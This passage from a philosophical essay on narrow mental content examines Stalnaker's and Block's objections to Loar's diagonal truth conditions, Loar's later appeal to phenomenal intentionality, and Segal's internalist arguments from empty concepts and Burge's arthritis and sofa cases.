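Another mismatch is that a diagonal has a truth value only in worlds where someone has the thought. A woman's thought that she is a philosopher ought to be true of a situation in which she is a philosopher but is thinking about lunch. The thought that someone is thinking ought to be false of a world without thinkers, but its diagonal has no truth value there. Realization conditions need not have this limitation, since things can be as a person conceives them even when nobody is conceiving them. Chalmers says in *The Components of Content* that his framework has much in common with Stalnaker's, but he builds similar contents from the possibilities that a thinker can't rule out a priori, and these need not contain the thought.

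Uriah Kriegel raised a different difficulty, about concepts. The table gives truth conditions for Oscar's whole thought, but it is less clear what it makes his concept *water* true of. Loar could say that it is true of H2O in some contexts and XYZ in others. But then, although the twins' complete thoughts share a truth condition, their *water* concepts share only a way of getting from a context to an extension, as on Fodor's view.

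### Is the thinker's own view of the world narrow?

Stalnaker's main objection would apply even if the diagonals fitted every case. Loar assumes that society shapes the language of belief reports but not the believer's own conception. Stalnaker thinks that a thinker's view of the world is no less "causally and socially infected" than that language.

Stalnaker also argued that narrow content, on this account, derives from actual and possible wide contents. To fill in a row of the beaker table, we have to know what Oscar's thought would be about in that context, which depends on facts both inside and outside him. We can read off the diagonal only after we have filled in the rows.

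His comparison with David Kaplan's theory of words like "I" and "tomorrow" shows why the order matters. On Kaplan's theory, the sentence "I am flying to Canberra tomorrow" has a fixed meaning, which comes first and, together with the speaker and the date, explains what the speaker says. For a diagonal proposition the explanation goes the other way, from what the sentence would say in various worlds to the pattern those contents form. Loar's example of the diary with the missing date suggests that he wants Kaplan's order, because a way of conceiving things is supposed to explain what people do. If psychological content were only a pattern in wide contents, it is hard to see how it could explain why Oscar reaches for the beaker.

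A defender of Loar can distinguish how we discover a content from what makes it the content it is. We can work out a hidden object's shape from its shadows, although the shape explains the shadows. Similarly, wide contents might reveal a way of conceiving that was there already. Davies argues that Oscar's surroundings caused his conception without being part of it, and that the conception helps to determine what he refers to. This is a good reply to the charge of causal infection, because H2O can produce the same conception in Oscar that XYZ produces in Twin Oscar. But it doesn't answer Burge, who holds that other people's usage helps to make a thought the thought it is, and is not only one of its causes.

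Loar had offered the beginnings of another reply in "A New Kind of Content" (1988), which appeared before Stalnaker's paper. There he compared the projection by which we understand other people's beliefs with the way we ascribe pain to others after knowing it from our own experience. If the comparison holds, we don't have to extract psychological content from a table of wide contents, because each of us first grasps it in our own case.

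This addresses the charge that narrow content is derivative better than it addresses the charge of infection. People project their own way of conceiving things, which they acquired among particular liquids and particular speakers. Being aware of it from the inside doesn't show that they would have had it in other surroundings. Loar's comparison with pain would help if conceiving, like pain, were fully present in experience. He came closer to arguing for this in 2003, when he separated a thought's directedness from its reference.

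Frank Jackson replied to Stalnaker's scepticism in *Narrow Content and Representation* (2003). He starts from the claim that to represent is to divide possibilities into those consistent with how things are represented and those that are not. He calls the consistent possibilities a state's content. He allows that there may be other legitimate notions of content, but says that anyone who takes representation seriously must accept this one. If Jackson is right, Oscar's way of conceiving the beaker has truth conditions provided it represents the beaker at all.

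Stalnaker can agree with this, since he uses the same picture of representation in his work on assertion and quotes Jackson's statement of it. He and Jackson disagree about what makes a state divide the possibilities the way it does. The thought that the beaker contains H2O also divides them, and its content is wide. So Jackson's starting point supports Loar's claim that ways of conceiving have truth conditions, but the claim that those truth conditions are narrow needs a separate argument.

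### What must stay the same across contexts?

The beaker table assumes that Oscar has the same thought in all three contexts. Block and Stalnaker asked in 1999 what has to stay the same across contexts for the thought to be the same. They argued that the likely answers all give the wrong results, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their argument using Oscar's belief that water is wet.

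Suppose Oscar believes that water is wet by having a certain sentence in a mental language. Holding only the symbols of that sentence fixed across worlds, whatever they mean, is too weak a constraint. The same symbols could mean that dogs have fur, just as the sounds of an English sentence could mean something else in another language. In a world with furry dogs but nothing like water, a thinker could use the sentence with that meaning. The sentence would then be true there, and so would the diagonal. But nobody would want to say that the narrow content of "water is wet" is true in a world without any watery liquid.

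We could instead hold the wide content fixed and consider only contexts in which the sentence means that water (H2O) is wet. This restriction is too strong, because the resulting content is not true for Twin Oscar, whose sentence is about XYZ. It would also remove the first row of the beaker table, and the diagonal would then no longer differ from an ordinary thought about H2O.

Holding the narrow content fixed would include Twin Oscar and exclude the furry dogs. But the procedure would then be circular, because we were using the diagonal to find out what the narrow content is, and we would need to know that already to construct the diagonal.

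Conceptual role is another candidate, since Loar individuates psychological content partly by it. A conceptual role is more than a bare symbol, because Oscar's sentence would presumably not lead him to expect wet hands when he reached into a stream if it meant that dogs have fur. It is also less than a wide content, because the twins share it. We can describe which thoughts lead to which others without first saying what any of them represents, so this proposal is not obviously circular.

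Identifying contents by their functional role works best for exact duplicates. Davies points out that the twins have the same functional organization, and that Stalnaker seems to accept that such twins would have the same narrow contents. But psychology also needs contents that ordinary people can share, and that one person can keep while learning new things. Stalnaker objects that Loar gives no basis for saying whether a narrow content has changed. If Oscar learns that water expands when it freezes, the role of his water concept changes a little. We could count roles as the same when they are similar enough, but then we need to know which similarities matter. The natural answer is that Oscar must still conceive of water in the same way, but this assumes we can already tell when two conceptions are the same.

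The first of Davies's two suggestions is that the requirement of truth already restricts the contexts. In a world where "arthritis" meant blue furry toys, Bert's thought that he has arthritis in his ankles would not be true, so it would not be realized there. The suggestion fails in the case of the furry dogs, where the thought is true even though it has the wrong meaning.

Davies also suggests holding fixed the thinker's experience as well as the conceptual role. Bert's thought involves a pain that he feels in his ankles and takes to be a disease, so this excludes worlds in which he is thinking about toys. This suggestion is more promising, and close to Loar's own emphasis on the subjective point of view. But experience can rule out the toys only if it already presents Bert's ankles to him as being some way. If it does, whether the thought is narrow depends on whether the experience itself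 has a narrow content.

Loar's psychological contents can therefore be truth-conditional in the sense that each divides possible situations into those that are as the thinker conceives them and those that are not. This is enough for Frege's constraint, because Oscar can accept that things are a certain way and Twin Oscar can accept the same thing. However, the situations must be centred on a thinker, and the ordinary truth condition about H2O still belongs to Oscar's wide content. Loar also does not independently explain why a conceptual role goes with one set of situations rather than another. He relies on each thinker's grasp of how he conceives things, so his claim that these truth conditions are narrow is only as well supported as the claim that this grasp does not depend on the thinker's surroundings.

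## How did Loar later explain the view from the inside?

In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, published in 2003 in a volume of essays on Burge, Loar withdrew his account of realization conditions. He had come to think that sets of possible situations reintroduce reference. Suppose Oscar conceives of a clear liquid in a beaker. He is right in situations that contain a clear liquid in a beaker, so his concepts *liquid* and *beaker* must already pick out liquids and beakers. An externalist, who thinks that content depends on the thinker's surroundings, can then ask what makes the concepts pick out those things.

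Loar now relied on phenomenal intentionality, the directedness at things that a mental state has because of what it is like to be in it. The idea was unusual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, the dominant view until fairly recently was that states directed at things (typically beliefs) and states with a felt character (typically pains) are independent categories.

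Loar also conceded that a person could coin a word for some way that things look to him and use it to report his own belief, so the clause in his report might fit a personal conception, as Pitt thinks it should. But he considered such a clause secondary, since the person must grasp the conception before he can give the word its meaning. In ordinary talk, people reporting beliefs convey conceptions "in the gaps between the words". If someone says that Guido thinks the woman over there resembles Greta Garbo, and Guido is looking at her, we understand that he is thinking of her by way of how she looks, although the clause does not mention looking.

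### Directedness without reference

An externalist could accept everything in the Guido example. Loar therefore states the case against narrow content again, this time without relying on belief reports:

1. Mental content is intentional, which means that thoughts are directed at things or purport to refer to them.
2. A thought can purport to refer only if something in it actually refers.
3. When a thought is about the outside world, its reference consists in causal, social or other relations to things outside the thinker.
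4. So the thinker's internal states do not fix the content of such thoughts, and an isolated brain could not share it.

The externalist claims that purporting to refer requires actual reference, even though people often think of things that do not exist. On this view, someone hallucinating may think "that horrifying animal" when no animal is there, but the thought still presents its object as an animal, and the concept *animal* does refer. A general concept can also fail to refer, but then it must get its content from other concepts that do refer.

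Loar still accepts that reference and truth depend on external relations, but he holds that a thought can be directed at the world even if nothing in it refers.

### Wide, narrow and debatable concepts

There is a more conservative way to defend narrow content, which is to say that some basic concepts refer to features of the world without the help of any external relation. To assess it, Loar divides concepts into three classes:

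- Wide concepts, such as *water*, *tiger* and *arthritis*, refer to different things in different surroundings, as the twin cases show.
- Narrow concepts refer to the same thing in any surroundings. The clearest examples are logical. If a symbol plays the role of "and" in someone's reasoning, it expresses conjunction on any planet. Loar presumes that mathematical and modal concepts are narrow too, and for convenience he adds concepts of one's own states, such as *this sensation*.
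- Debatable concepts include *cause*, *physical object* and spatial concepts such as *between*. Loar found that philosophers' intuitions about these were much less settled than their intuitions about *water*.

The conservative internalist counts the debatable concepts as narrow and defines the wide ones in terms of them. "Water" might then mean something like "the stuff of such-and-such a kind that causes our use of 'water'". The twins would share this definition and still refer to different liquids, because "our" picks out different speakers on each planet. Putnam accused internalists of treating reference as magic, as if the mind could reach out and grasp things. Loar thinks this is unfair to the conservative view, because "and" refers to conjunction without any magic. All there is to its reference is that "P and Q" is true if and only if P and Q.

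The conservative view therefore requires *between* to be more like *and* than like *water*, but Loar thinks the reverse. Spatial concepts, he argues, would be empty if sight and touch did not point us, at least vaguely, to relations "of that general sort". What a visual "that" refers to depends on what the thinker sees, and seeing something requires being suitably related to it. If spatial concepts are wide for this reason, the conservative internalist has too few narrow concepts left to define the others.

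Much of Loar's later view depends on this argument, which he offers tentatively. An opponent could say that pointing helps people acquire spatial concepts, but that what those concepts refer to is determined by their structure, such as the rules for reasoning about what lies between what. If so, even an isolated brain could think about spatial relations, and Loar would have had less reason to give up narrow truth conditions.

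### Why conceptual role is not enough

Loar still thinks conceptual role is central to distinguishing one thought from another, but he finds it "too blank" to be, on its own, what we have in mind when we consider how somebody conceives things. There is something it is like to think, and a set of dispositions to draw inferences leaves this out.

When Loar attends to his own visual experience, he finds objects laid out in space, not raw sensations that could be added to conceptual roles to fill the gap. He cannot separate what seeing is like from its being directed at things, so adding experience to conceptual roles also adds directedness. An externalist will say that this directedness, like any other, depends on reference, so Loar has to show that it does not.

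### The lemon case

Loar's main example is a person who looks at a series of indistinguishable lemons, in the same light and with his eyes in the same position. Of each lemon he thinks, "That's yellow." He then learns that some of the lemons were hallucinations, produced through wires. Loar expects most people to agree that all the thoughts presented their objects to him in the same way.

Loar concludes that each thought, and the experience behind it, is visually directed at a single object, and that this directedness is not a relation to any object. The thoughts cannot have a lemon in common, because in some cases there was no lemon. Nor can they share the thought that the person is seeing some lemon or other, because each time he was thinking about *that* one.

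Some philosophers, including Gilbert Harman, would say that a hallucination has an object that does not exist. Loar replies that this does not give hallucinating and seeing anything in common. When a person sees a real lemon, there is no second, merely apparent lemon before him. In his case "having an object" means being related to a piece of fruit, while the hallucinator has nothing to be related to.

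Loar takes directedness to belong to how an experience presents things, as opposed to what it presents. If someone closes one eye and stretches the other with his fingers, a bowl of apples looks blurry, but the apples themselves do not seem to him to be blurry. Picasso's portraits of Marie-Thérèse Walter likewise depict an ordinary woman in a distorted way. These examples make it plausible that experience has a "how" as well as a "what", but they do not show that the "how" could stay the same if nothing in the experience referred, since the apples and the woman are both real.

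Loar admits that the lemon case has a similar limit. The hallucinated lemon still looks like a roundish object at a certain distance, and an externalist can say that the concepts of shape and distance refer. So the case shows at most that a thought can be directed without having a particular object, which Burge already accepts.

### From lemons to the isolated brain

Loar next considers what he calls recognitional concepts, by which a person picks out a kind of thing from the way its members look or feel. Somebody who knows a species of elm by sight but not by name might wonder whether there are trees of that kind in Philadelphia, without having any particular tree in mind. Loar thinks this person could have the same concept in a world where the trees that look this way belong to a different species, or to no single species. If so, a concept can be directed at a kind no matter which kind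 it refers to, and even if it refers to none. Loar treats basic spatial concepts, such as *curved* and *between*, as recognitional concepts too.

Loar then considers an exact duplicate of somebody's brain that has always lived in a vat, cut off from the normal causes of experience. We can seemingly imagine what being this brain is like, and what we imagine includes apparent lemons and elms as well as twinges and pains. But if Loar is right about reference, the brain cannot refer to lemons, elms or even spatial relations. If its experiences are still directed in the way ours are, directedness does not depend on reference at any level.

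"All externalists abandon me at this point," Loar writes. In the earlier cases the thinker always had some other concepts that referred, and it is natural to suspect that those concepts gave the rest their content. Loar replies that although the elm concept needs other concepts with content, it does not follow that their content must be external. He is right, but this shows only that his position is consistent. He acknowledges that imagining the brain does not prove that it has such experiences. He claims that the idea makes sense, and that externalists have been wrong to call it incoherent.

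### Concepts that do not look like anything

Most concepts do not go with a particular look or feel. Loar gives the example of Fiona, who thinks that a woman can become a mother by adopting a child. When her friends tell her that "mother" means a biological relation, she answers that the word means what *she* means by it. She could not define her concept by appearances alone, because she would need other concepts such as *child*, *female* and *raising*, which are no easier to define that way. Loar says that such concepts get their content from their connections with one another and with recognitional concepts, such as those of children and attentive behaviour. A person grasps how *mother* is directed at the world by following these connections, which keep leading back to perception. He thinks this also answers the complaint that conceptual roles are blank.

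The arthritis patient's concept works in much the same way, except that he defers to other people. Whether he defers depends on his own thinking, such as his readiness to let a doctor correct him. Because he defers, other people's usage determines what his word "arthritis" refers to. An isolated brain could have a concept with the same role, but it would have no one to defer to, and Loar thinks its concept would probably not refer to anything.

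### Content without truth conditions

On this account, Oscar's and Twin Oscar's thoughts are directed at a liquid in the same way, but this shared directedness does not by itself determine how the world must be for either thought to be true. The internal content of a thought about the outside world therefore does not consist in truth conditions.

This revives the worry that nobody can accept something that cannot be true or false. Loar has a good answer in Oscar's case, because the thought Oscar accepts has wide truth conditions, and Frege's constraint can still distinguish the ways he might think it. The answer does not help with the isolated brain, which seems to judge that a lemon is yellow although nothing would make its judgement true.

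The brain's logical thoughts are an exception. If logical and mathematical concepts are narrow, as Loar supposes, the brain's thought that seven is prime has the same truth condition as anyone else's. Loar's denial of narrow truth conditions therefore applies only to thoughts about the outside world.

### Horgan and Tienson on the crooked picture

Horgan and Tienson (2002) also defended phenomenal intentionality, but they held that it does determine truth conditions. They call two creatures phenomenal duplicates if their experiences are exactly alike throughout their lives. Suppose a person seems to see a picture hanging crooked. All of his phenomenal duplicates have the same experience. It may be accurate for some and not for others, but for each of them it is accurate only if there is a picture in front of the creature and that picture is crooked. Horgan and Tienson support this by pointing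 out that all the duplicates would check the experience in the same way. A duplicate might seem to hold a level against the frame and find that the wall is uneven, or discover that the picture is a hologram.

Horgan and Tienson extend this to belief. If Alfred and Bertrand look at different barns and each says, "That's an old barn," their statements have different wide truth conditions, because the truth of each depends on a different barn. But both statements also require that the speaker be looking at a real barn, not a papier-mâché imitation, and that it be old. Horgan and Tienson call these requirements narrow truth conditions and think they are more fundamental. Similarly, when people think about cats, they presuppose that the small furry creatures that meow and drink milk belong to some natural kind. Their surroundings determine which kind, but their experience already settles what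 would satisfy the presupposition.

Farkas (2008), in *Phenomenal Intentionality without Compromise*, quotes a proposal that Horgan and Tienson made with George Graham in 2004 for stating such conditions without mentioning anything external. They allow only logical expressions, certain first-person words such as "I", and words for properties and relations that the thinker can refer to without relying on his surroundings. This brings back the dispute about Loar's debatable concepts, because Horgan and Tienson need spatial concepts such as *crooked* and *in front of* to be narrow, and Loar thinks they are wide.

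The point about checking does not settle the matter, because when an isolated brain seems to hold up a level, it only has another experience of the kind whose content is in question. Its experiences may fit together well, but this does not show that they are about crookedness. Papineau, discussing a similar proposal by Mendelovici, finds it hard to make sense of a kind of truth that does not depend on the environment at all. But a person who seems to see a crooked picture assumes that it might turn out to be straight, and Horgan and Tienson explain this more directly than Loar does. Loar has to say that such experiences can be mistaken only because the people who have them are related to real pictures and walls.

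Farkas thinks that both sides concede too much to externalism. The thought that the inventor of bifocals was a man is about Benjamin Franklin. In a world where Deborah Franklin invented them, a phenomenal duplicate's thought would be about her, yet most philosophers would say that the content was the same. Farkas proposes that thoughts about Bill Clinton likewise have a single, narrow content, and that the thinker's surroundings only help to determine whom they are about. This avoids positing a second content that is hard to put into words. Farkas accepts that the same content can then be true for one thinker and false for another in the same world.

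### Burge's reply

Burge answered Loar in the same volume. According to *Philosophy of Lang*, Reboul's (2004) review of the book, Burge doubted that Loar had a good reason to want an internalist view at all. Loar had started from the idea that our ways of conceiving things are in the head and are essentially directed at the world, which suggests that directedness is in the head too. Burge replied that "spatial location is not the central issue". A scar from a duel is on a man's cheek, but he could not have it without having been in a duel. Similarly, a thought could occur in someone's head and still be the thought it is partly because of his surroundings.

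Burge also denied that failures of reference are a problem for his view, which does not require every thought to refer. Reboul reports that Burge replied to another contributor that the individuation of attitudes presupposes "a background of referential success". Someone who hallucinates a lemon normally has such a background, because he has seen many real objects.

So the lemon case is no evidence against Burge. Loar can answer that an isolated brain has never had a background of success, yet its experiences seem to be directed as ours are. But a follower of Burge does not have to accept this about a brain that has always been in a vat. Loar can also say that his motive was to describe something we find when we attend to our own experience, and that this does not depend on where thoughts are located. Burge could agree that we find it and still ask how we know it would be there whatever our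 surroundings had been.

### Can perception supply the content of abstract concepts?

Pitt agrees with Loar that experience determines internal content but thinks that sensory experience is too limited to determine it. Concepts such as *entailment* and *transfinite ordinal* have no sensory content, and he does not see how links to sensory concepts could provide it. Even *triangle* is a problem because no drawing shows triangles in general, even though people may form the concept after seeing drawings of them.

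Loar can answer part of this objection with his class of narrow concepts. If the role of *entailment* in reasoning determines what the concept contributes to the truth of a thought, the concept needs no sensory content. Nor does it need phenomenal directedness, since it does not purport to pick out anything in the thinker's surroundings. But then internal content is no longer all of one kind. Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, asks what the phenomenology of the concept "and" could be, and doubts that perception and conceptual role give rise to the same property. Loar would do better to admit that they do not. For *triangle* he can appeal to an ability to group shapes together, much as he says that we recognise physical objects in general without having an image of one.

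Pitt's further objection is harder to meet. A mental state's connections to other states do not usually change what it is like to be in that state. If a concept's phenomenal character determines its content, then Fiona's connections between *mother* and other concepts might reveal the content of *mother*, but they could not determine it. Loar says that the intentional properties of such concepts are dispositional, so he would probably deny that each concept has its own felt content. But then much of our thinking is phenomenal only because of what it is connected to.

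Pitt's own solution is that thinking has a distinctive feel, different from that of any sensation, and that this feel constitutes the content of concepts. Horgan and Tienson, who hold a similar view, say that thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts do. Wilson tried a comparable experiment on himself. When he thought that George Bush was President, he noticed images and sounds from a speech on CNN. When he had the same thought again after a short break, he noticed nothing in particular. His introspection is weak evidence, but so is that of the philosophers who report the opposite. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue more generally that if experience determined content, content would have to vary with experience in a certain way, and that Horgan, Tienson and Graham have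 not shown that it does.

### Is experience itself narrow?

All of this assumes that experience does not depend on the thinker's surroundings, an assumption Wilson questions. Susan Hurley, Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë have argued that seeing partly consists in actively exploring one's surroundings with one's body. Wilson says that for someone who holds such a view, an isolated brain that sees as we do is no easier to conceive than a box of air that does. He describes feeling the back of his chair press against his own back, and finds that he cannot say how this would feel to something without a body unless he simply assumes that it would feel the same. Other philosophers go further. Pautz, in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, describes theories on which colours and smells are physical properties of things outside us, and we are conscious of them only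 if our senses are suitably connected to them.

Loar had considered the suspicion that what people find in experience depends on their theories. Wilson quotes Loar's answer from *Transparent Experience and the Availability of Qualia* (2002), that "theory does not create the phenomenology". Loar thinks theories affect how we interpret experience, but the experience is there to be interpreted. This is a fair defence of his description of the lemons, which he and Wilson can both check against their own experience. It helps much less with the isolated brain, because nobody can check what it is like to be one.

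Loar relies on imagination, whereas Horgan and Tienson offer an argument. They claim that surroundings affect experience only by stimulating the sense organs, which send signals to the brain. They conclude that the same brain activity would produce the same experience even if the activity had entirely different causes. The externalists that Wilson and Pautz describe can accept the causal claim. But Horgan and Tienson also assume that brain activity is sufficient for experience, which these externalists deny.

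Narrow content could survive even if experience required a body, because it has to be the same only for duplicates of the whole thinker, and an isolated brain duplicates only part of one. Oscar and Twin Oscar could still share their experience, since both have bodies and the liquids they drink look and taste the same. But Loar would lose the example of the isolated brain, which is his best case for directedness without any reference. The more serious threat to narrow content is the claim that experience also requires suitable surroundings, because an exact duplicate of Oscar, body included, could exist where there was nothing to see or touch.

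## Why does Segal hold that ordinary content is already narrow?

Segal calls the content that explains reasoning and behaviour "cognitive content". He agrees with Loar that this content is narrow. Loar thinks that ordinary belief reports express something else, but Segal thinks that they attribute cognitive content to people. In his book, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes narrow content as "a variety of ordinary representation".

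Segal's main reason for holding that ordinary content is already narrow is that people have concepts of kinds that do not exist. He does not rely on Fodor's argument that psychology must ignore surroundings because causal powers are intrinsic. In *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns* (2004), Segal points out that sciences often distinguish exact duplicates. A duplicate of Jupiter that orbited no star would not be a planet, and astronomy probably has no use for a category that includes both. He also finds talk of causal powers ambiguous, since a person who moves to the Moon can lift more there but is no stronger. Because science in general does not favour narrow categories, Segal needs reasons that come from psychology.

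### The argument from empty kind concepts

Eighteenth-century chemists such as Georg Stahl explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. No such substance exists, so *phlogiston* is an empty kind concept, one meant to pick out a natural kind that is not there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds witches and ghosts as possible examples. The argument it reports from Segal's book has five steps:

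1. Stahl's concept of phlogiston helps to explain how he reasoned and what he did.
2. There is no phlogiston, so no real kind in his surroundings gave the concept its content.
3. So a kind concept can have cognitive content without the help of a real kind.
4. Concepts of real kinds explain reasoning and action in the same way. As long as people think that a kind exists, they draw the same inferences and do the same things whether or not they are right.
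5. So the cognitive content of a concept such as *water* does not depend on a real kind either.

Someone might deny the first step by holding that empty concepts have no content of their own. Fodor came close to this view for names. He held that the belief that Gunther fought with Hagen and the belief that Fafnir fought with Hagen have the same incomplete content, because all three are legendary figures. Segal replies with the example of Helga, who believes that Gunther fought with Hagen and that Gunther is king of the Gibichungs, and concludes that the king of the Gibichungs fought with Hagen. If Fodor were right, the same beliefs would equally well explain her concluding that Fafnir, a dragon, fought with Hagen. Fodor did allow different empty kind concepts, such as *phlogiston* and *ectoplasm*, to have different contents, so he could accept the first step for the cases that matter here.

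The second step is true, but it does not show that Stahl's concept is narrow. He thought of phlogiston as something that burning releases, so if his concept of burning is wide, his concept of phlogiston may be wide too. He also shared the word with other chemists, and a follower of Burge would say that their usage helped determine what he thought. The argument rules out only the contribution that Putnam described, which comes from the hidden nature of a real kind, so Segal needs a separate reply to Burge.

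An externalist is most likely to reject the fourth step. Even if Stahl reasoned about phlogiston much as other people reason about water, it does not follow that the two concepts have the same sort of content.

### Dry Earth

The fourth step is easier to assess with a case closer to Oscar's, that of Dry Earth. Its people are our duplicates, and it seems to them that they have rivers, lakes and a clear liquid in their taps, but this is an illusion and their planet has no such liquid. Korman (2006), in *What Externalists Should Say About Dry Earth*, sets out the dilemma that Segal's book poses about their word "water". Either it would apply to any liquid with the right superficial features, or it could not apply to anything. Segal thinks the first answer fits our intuitions, but he says it would be ad hoc for externalists, who say something quite different about *water* on Earth. The second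 answer is the natural extension of their view, but he rejects it.

Korman denies that the first answer is ad hoc. He defines a natural kind as one whose actual instances all share a distinctive physical constitution. An empty concept has no instances, so it is not a natural-kind concept, and externalists need not treat it like *water*, just as they need not treat *food* or *shelter* that way. He suggests that our word "water" has conditional rules. If the samples around us share a constitution, the word applies only to things with that constitution. If the samples vary wildly, or if there turns out to be no water, it applies to whatever has the superficial features we thought water had. To support the last rule, he imagines that our rivers and lakes have been a hallucination, which fades, and that years later a clear, drinkable liquid rains down. Surely, he says, we would be right to call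 it water.

This is a good answer to the charge of being ad hoc, because it gives externalists a principled reason to treat empty and non-empty concepts differently. But it doesn't explain why Oscar and his Dry Earth duplicate both go to the tap. Korman's externalist has to explain the same behaviour by two different contents. Korman also thinks that the conditional rules reflect what speakers intend. If he is right, and if those intentions are narrow, the duplicates share the rules, and their surroundings determine only which rule applies. A defender of narrow content can then say that the whole set of rules explains the trip to the tap. Korman says that externalists need not count the rules as part of the concept, but if they don't, they need another account of what the duplicates have in common.

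Segal has a second argument from Dry Earth. Even externalists should agree that the physical facts about a whole world determine which concepts its inhabitants have. Everything physical on Dry Earth has a duplicate on Earth, which has water as well, so we should have all the concepts that Dry Earth's inhabitants have. Korman refers to Sarah Sawyer's answer, "Sufficient Absences". As the title suggests, an externalist can say that what a world lacks also matters. This seems right, since a man who is alone in a house stops being alone when somebody else comes in, although everything that was there before is still there.

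In *Keep Making Sense*, Segal relies less on intuitions about such cases and asks which notion of content the best psychology would use. He imagines a duplicate of Stahl in a world where the phlogiston theory is true. If a psychology gives the two chemists the same content, its generalizations can cover both, and Segal thinks nothing is lost. This supports the fourth step better than the intuitions do, because it gives a reason to prefer a single explanation of both chemists to a separate one for each. But an externalist could reply that something is lost, since only the duplicate can collect phlogiston.

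### What does Burge's patient mean by "arthritis"?

Segal's answer to Burge is that the patient, whom he calls Alf, has a different concept, which he mistakenly expresses with the word "arthritis". Segal (2006), in *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*, a draft of a paper published in 2008, defends this answer by distinguishing two versions of "consumerism", the view that speakers take over the meanings of public words and don't produce their own:

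- Strong consumerism: each public word typically has one cognitive content, and speakers express that content when they use the word.
- Weak consumerism: experts typically help to determine what a speaker's concept is true of, and the concept's cognitive content determines what it is true of.

A weak consumerist can admit that Alf and his doctor have different cognitive contents. But she will still say that Alf's content differs from his twin's, because the experts in their communities apply "arthritis" to different conditions.

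Buckley's *Social Externalism, Segal and Contradictory Intuitions* reconstructs the book's argument against strong consumerism as follows. Doctors use "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" to express one concept. Alf says that he has arthritis in his thigh but denies that he has an inflammation of the joints there. Since he is rational, he must be using two concepts, but strong consumerism would give him the doctors' single concept both times. Burge had denied that synonyms are always interchangeable in belief reports, so Segal has another version with only one word. In this version, someone thinks that "coffee" names two different things, and that all of one but none of the other comes from exotic countries.

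In the later paper, Segal adapts Loar's "arthrite" case. In his version, Alf has learned the French word properly, and he says in English that he has arthritis in his thigh but denies it in French. Segal regards this argument as almost as conclusive as an informal argument in philosophy can be.

Segal admits that his argument against weak consumerism is less conclusive. Alf now means arthritis by "arthrite", so Segal sees no good reason to think that Alf's other concept, the one he expresses by "arthritis", is true only of arthritis. That concept plays the same part in Alf's thinking as in his twin's, so Segal concludes that it has the same content for both.

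But a person can have two concepts of one thing, as in Kripke's Paderewski case, where both of the man's concepts refer to the same person. So even if Alf has a good concept of arthritis under its French name, his English one might also be true only of arthritis. Since Alf accepts the doctor's correction, Segal has to say that Alf defers to doctors about the word "arthritis" without letting them determine what his concept is true of.

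### The man who doubts that sofas are for sitting on

Burge published another case in 1986 in which the thinker, whom Segal calls Arthur, knows the usual definition but rejects it. Arthur has heard that sofas are for sitting on but thinks this is a delusion or a cover story. He believes that most sofas would collapse under a person's weight and that they are really works of art or religious objects. His twin lives where the things that look like sofas really are works of art or religious objects. According to Burge, Arthur has false beliefs about sofas, whereas his twin has no beliefs about sofas.

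Segal asks what Arthur would say about a long, upholstered seat made purely for sitting on. If Arthur says it isn't a sofa, his concept isn't true of ordinary sofas. If he says it is an unusual sofa, his concept is true of ordinary sofas but also of fragile objects of worship. Either way, his concept isn't true of all and only sofas. Unlike Alf, Arthur has heard the experts and disagrees with them, so it is hard to see why their usage should determine what his concept is true of. Segal concludes that we should attribute the same cognitive content to Arthur and his twin.

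Segal illustrates Arthur's broader concept with a story about a secret religious order that worships delicate sofas in a great hall in the Alps. He says that readers who can imagine this have stopped using "sofa" in its normal sense, because sofas are by definition for sitting on. His reply depends on this claim, but Burge offered his case to show that people can sensibly doubt such definitions. Readers who follow Segal's story without feeling that the word has changed its meaning have some reason to side with Burge.

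### Does Segal assume what Burge denies?

Jessica Brown objected in a 2002 review that Segal relies on a version of Frege's constraint without defending it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought externalists could either reject the constraint or try to accommodate it. The encyclopedia adds that Segal began to defend it implicitly in 2003, and that externalists who reject it have rarely offered a replacement.

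Buckley goes further and says that Segal's argument against consumerism begs the question, because it shows that consumerism and Frege's constraint conflict but not which of them we should give up. Joseph Owens began from much the same conflict and gave up the constraint. He thought it basic to ordinary practice that a normal speaker who sincerely agrees to a sentence believes what it expresses. He thought Frege's constraint depends on a doubtful Cartesian idea, that people can always tell by reflection whether their beliefs contradict one another.

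Buckley is right that the argument so far gives no reason to prefer Segal's conclusion to Owens's. But Segal can defend the constraint without appealing to introspection. Other people need to distinguish Alf's two concepts to predict what he will do. He would accept treatment in his thigh for "arthritis" but refuse it for "inflammation of the joints". A follower of Burge can grant this but say that Alf has one concept that he understands in two ways. Burge distinguishes the concept a word expresses from how a speaker would explain it on reflection. Alf and his doctor would share the concept but explain it differently.

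Buckley sees that this distinction raises a problem for Burge. As in Davies's ointment example, the understanding that Alf and his twin share makes it rational for each of them to treat his thigh. If everyday explanation is mainly about what it is rational for people to do, then their own understanding seems to be the cognitive content, as Segal says.

Buckley suggests that externalists reply that Alf's own understanding consists of public concepts. We can say that he thinks arthritis can occur in a muscle, using "muscle" in its ordinary sense. If the twin's community also used "thigh", "old" and "auntie" differently, we could hardly say what the twins had in common, and Buckley thinks we would no longer be inclined to say they shared any important content. But this may show only that we lack words for what they share. Loar had already claimed that we lack such words, and Segal would invent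 some.

The argument from empty concepts hardly depends on Frege's constraint. It requires *phlogiston* and *ghost* to differ in content even though neither is true of anything, and an externalist can accept this while rejecting the constraint. So the objections from Brown and Buckley do not affect it directly. But without a successful reply to Burge, the argument leaves open whether other speakers help determine the content of both empty and non-empty concepts.

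### Everyday and developmental psychology

Segal says that the psychology of ordinary people and scientists is "already, at root, internalist" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Belief reports pose a difficulty for this view, since many people think that "He believes he has arthritis in his thigh" is true of Alf and false of his twin. Segal proposes that a report is true if the content of the reporter's sentence is similar enough to that of one of the person's beliefs, and that how similar it must be depends on the conversation.

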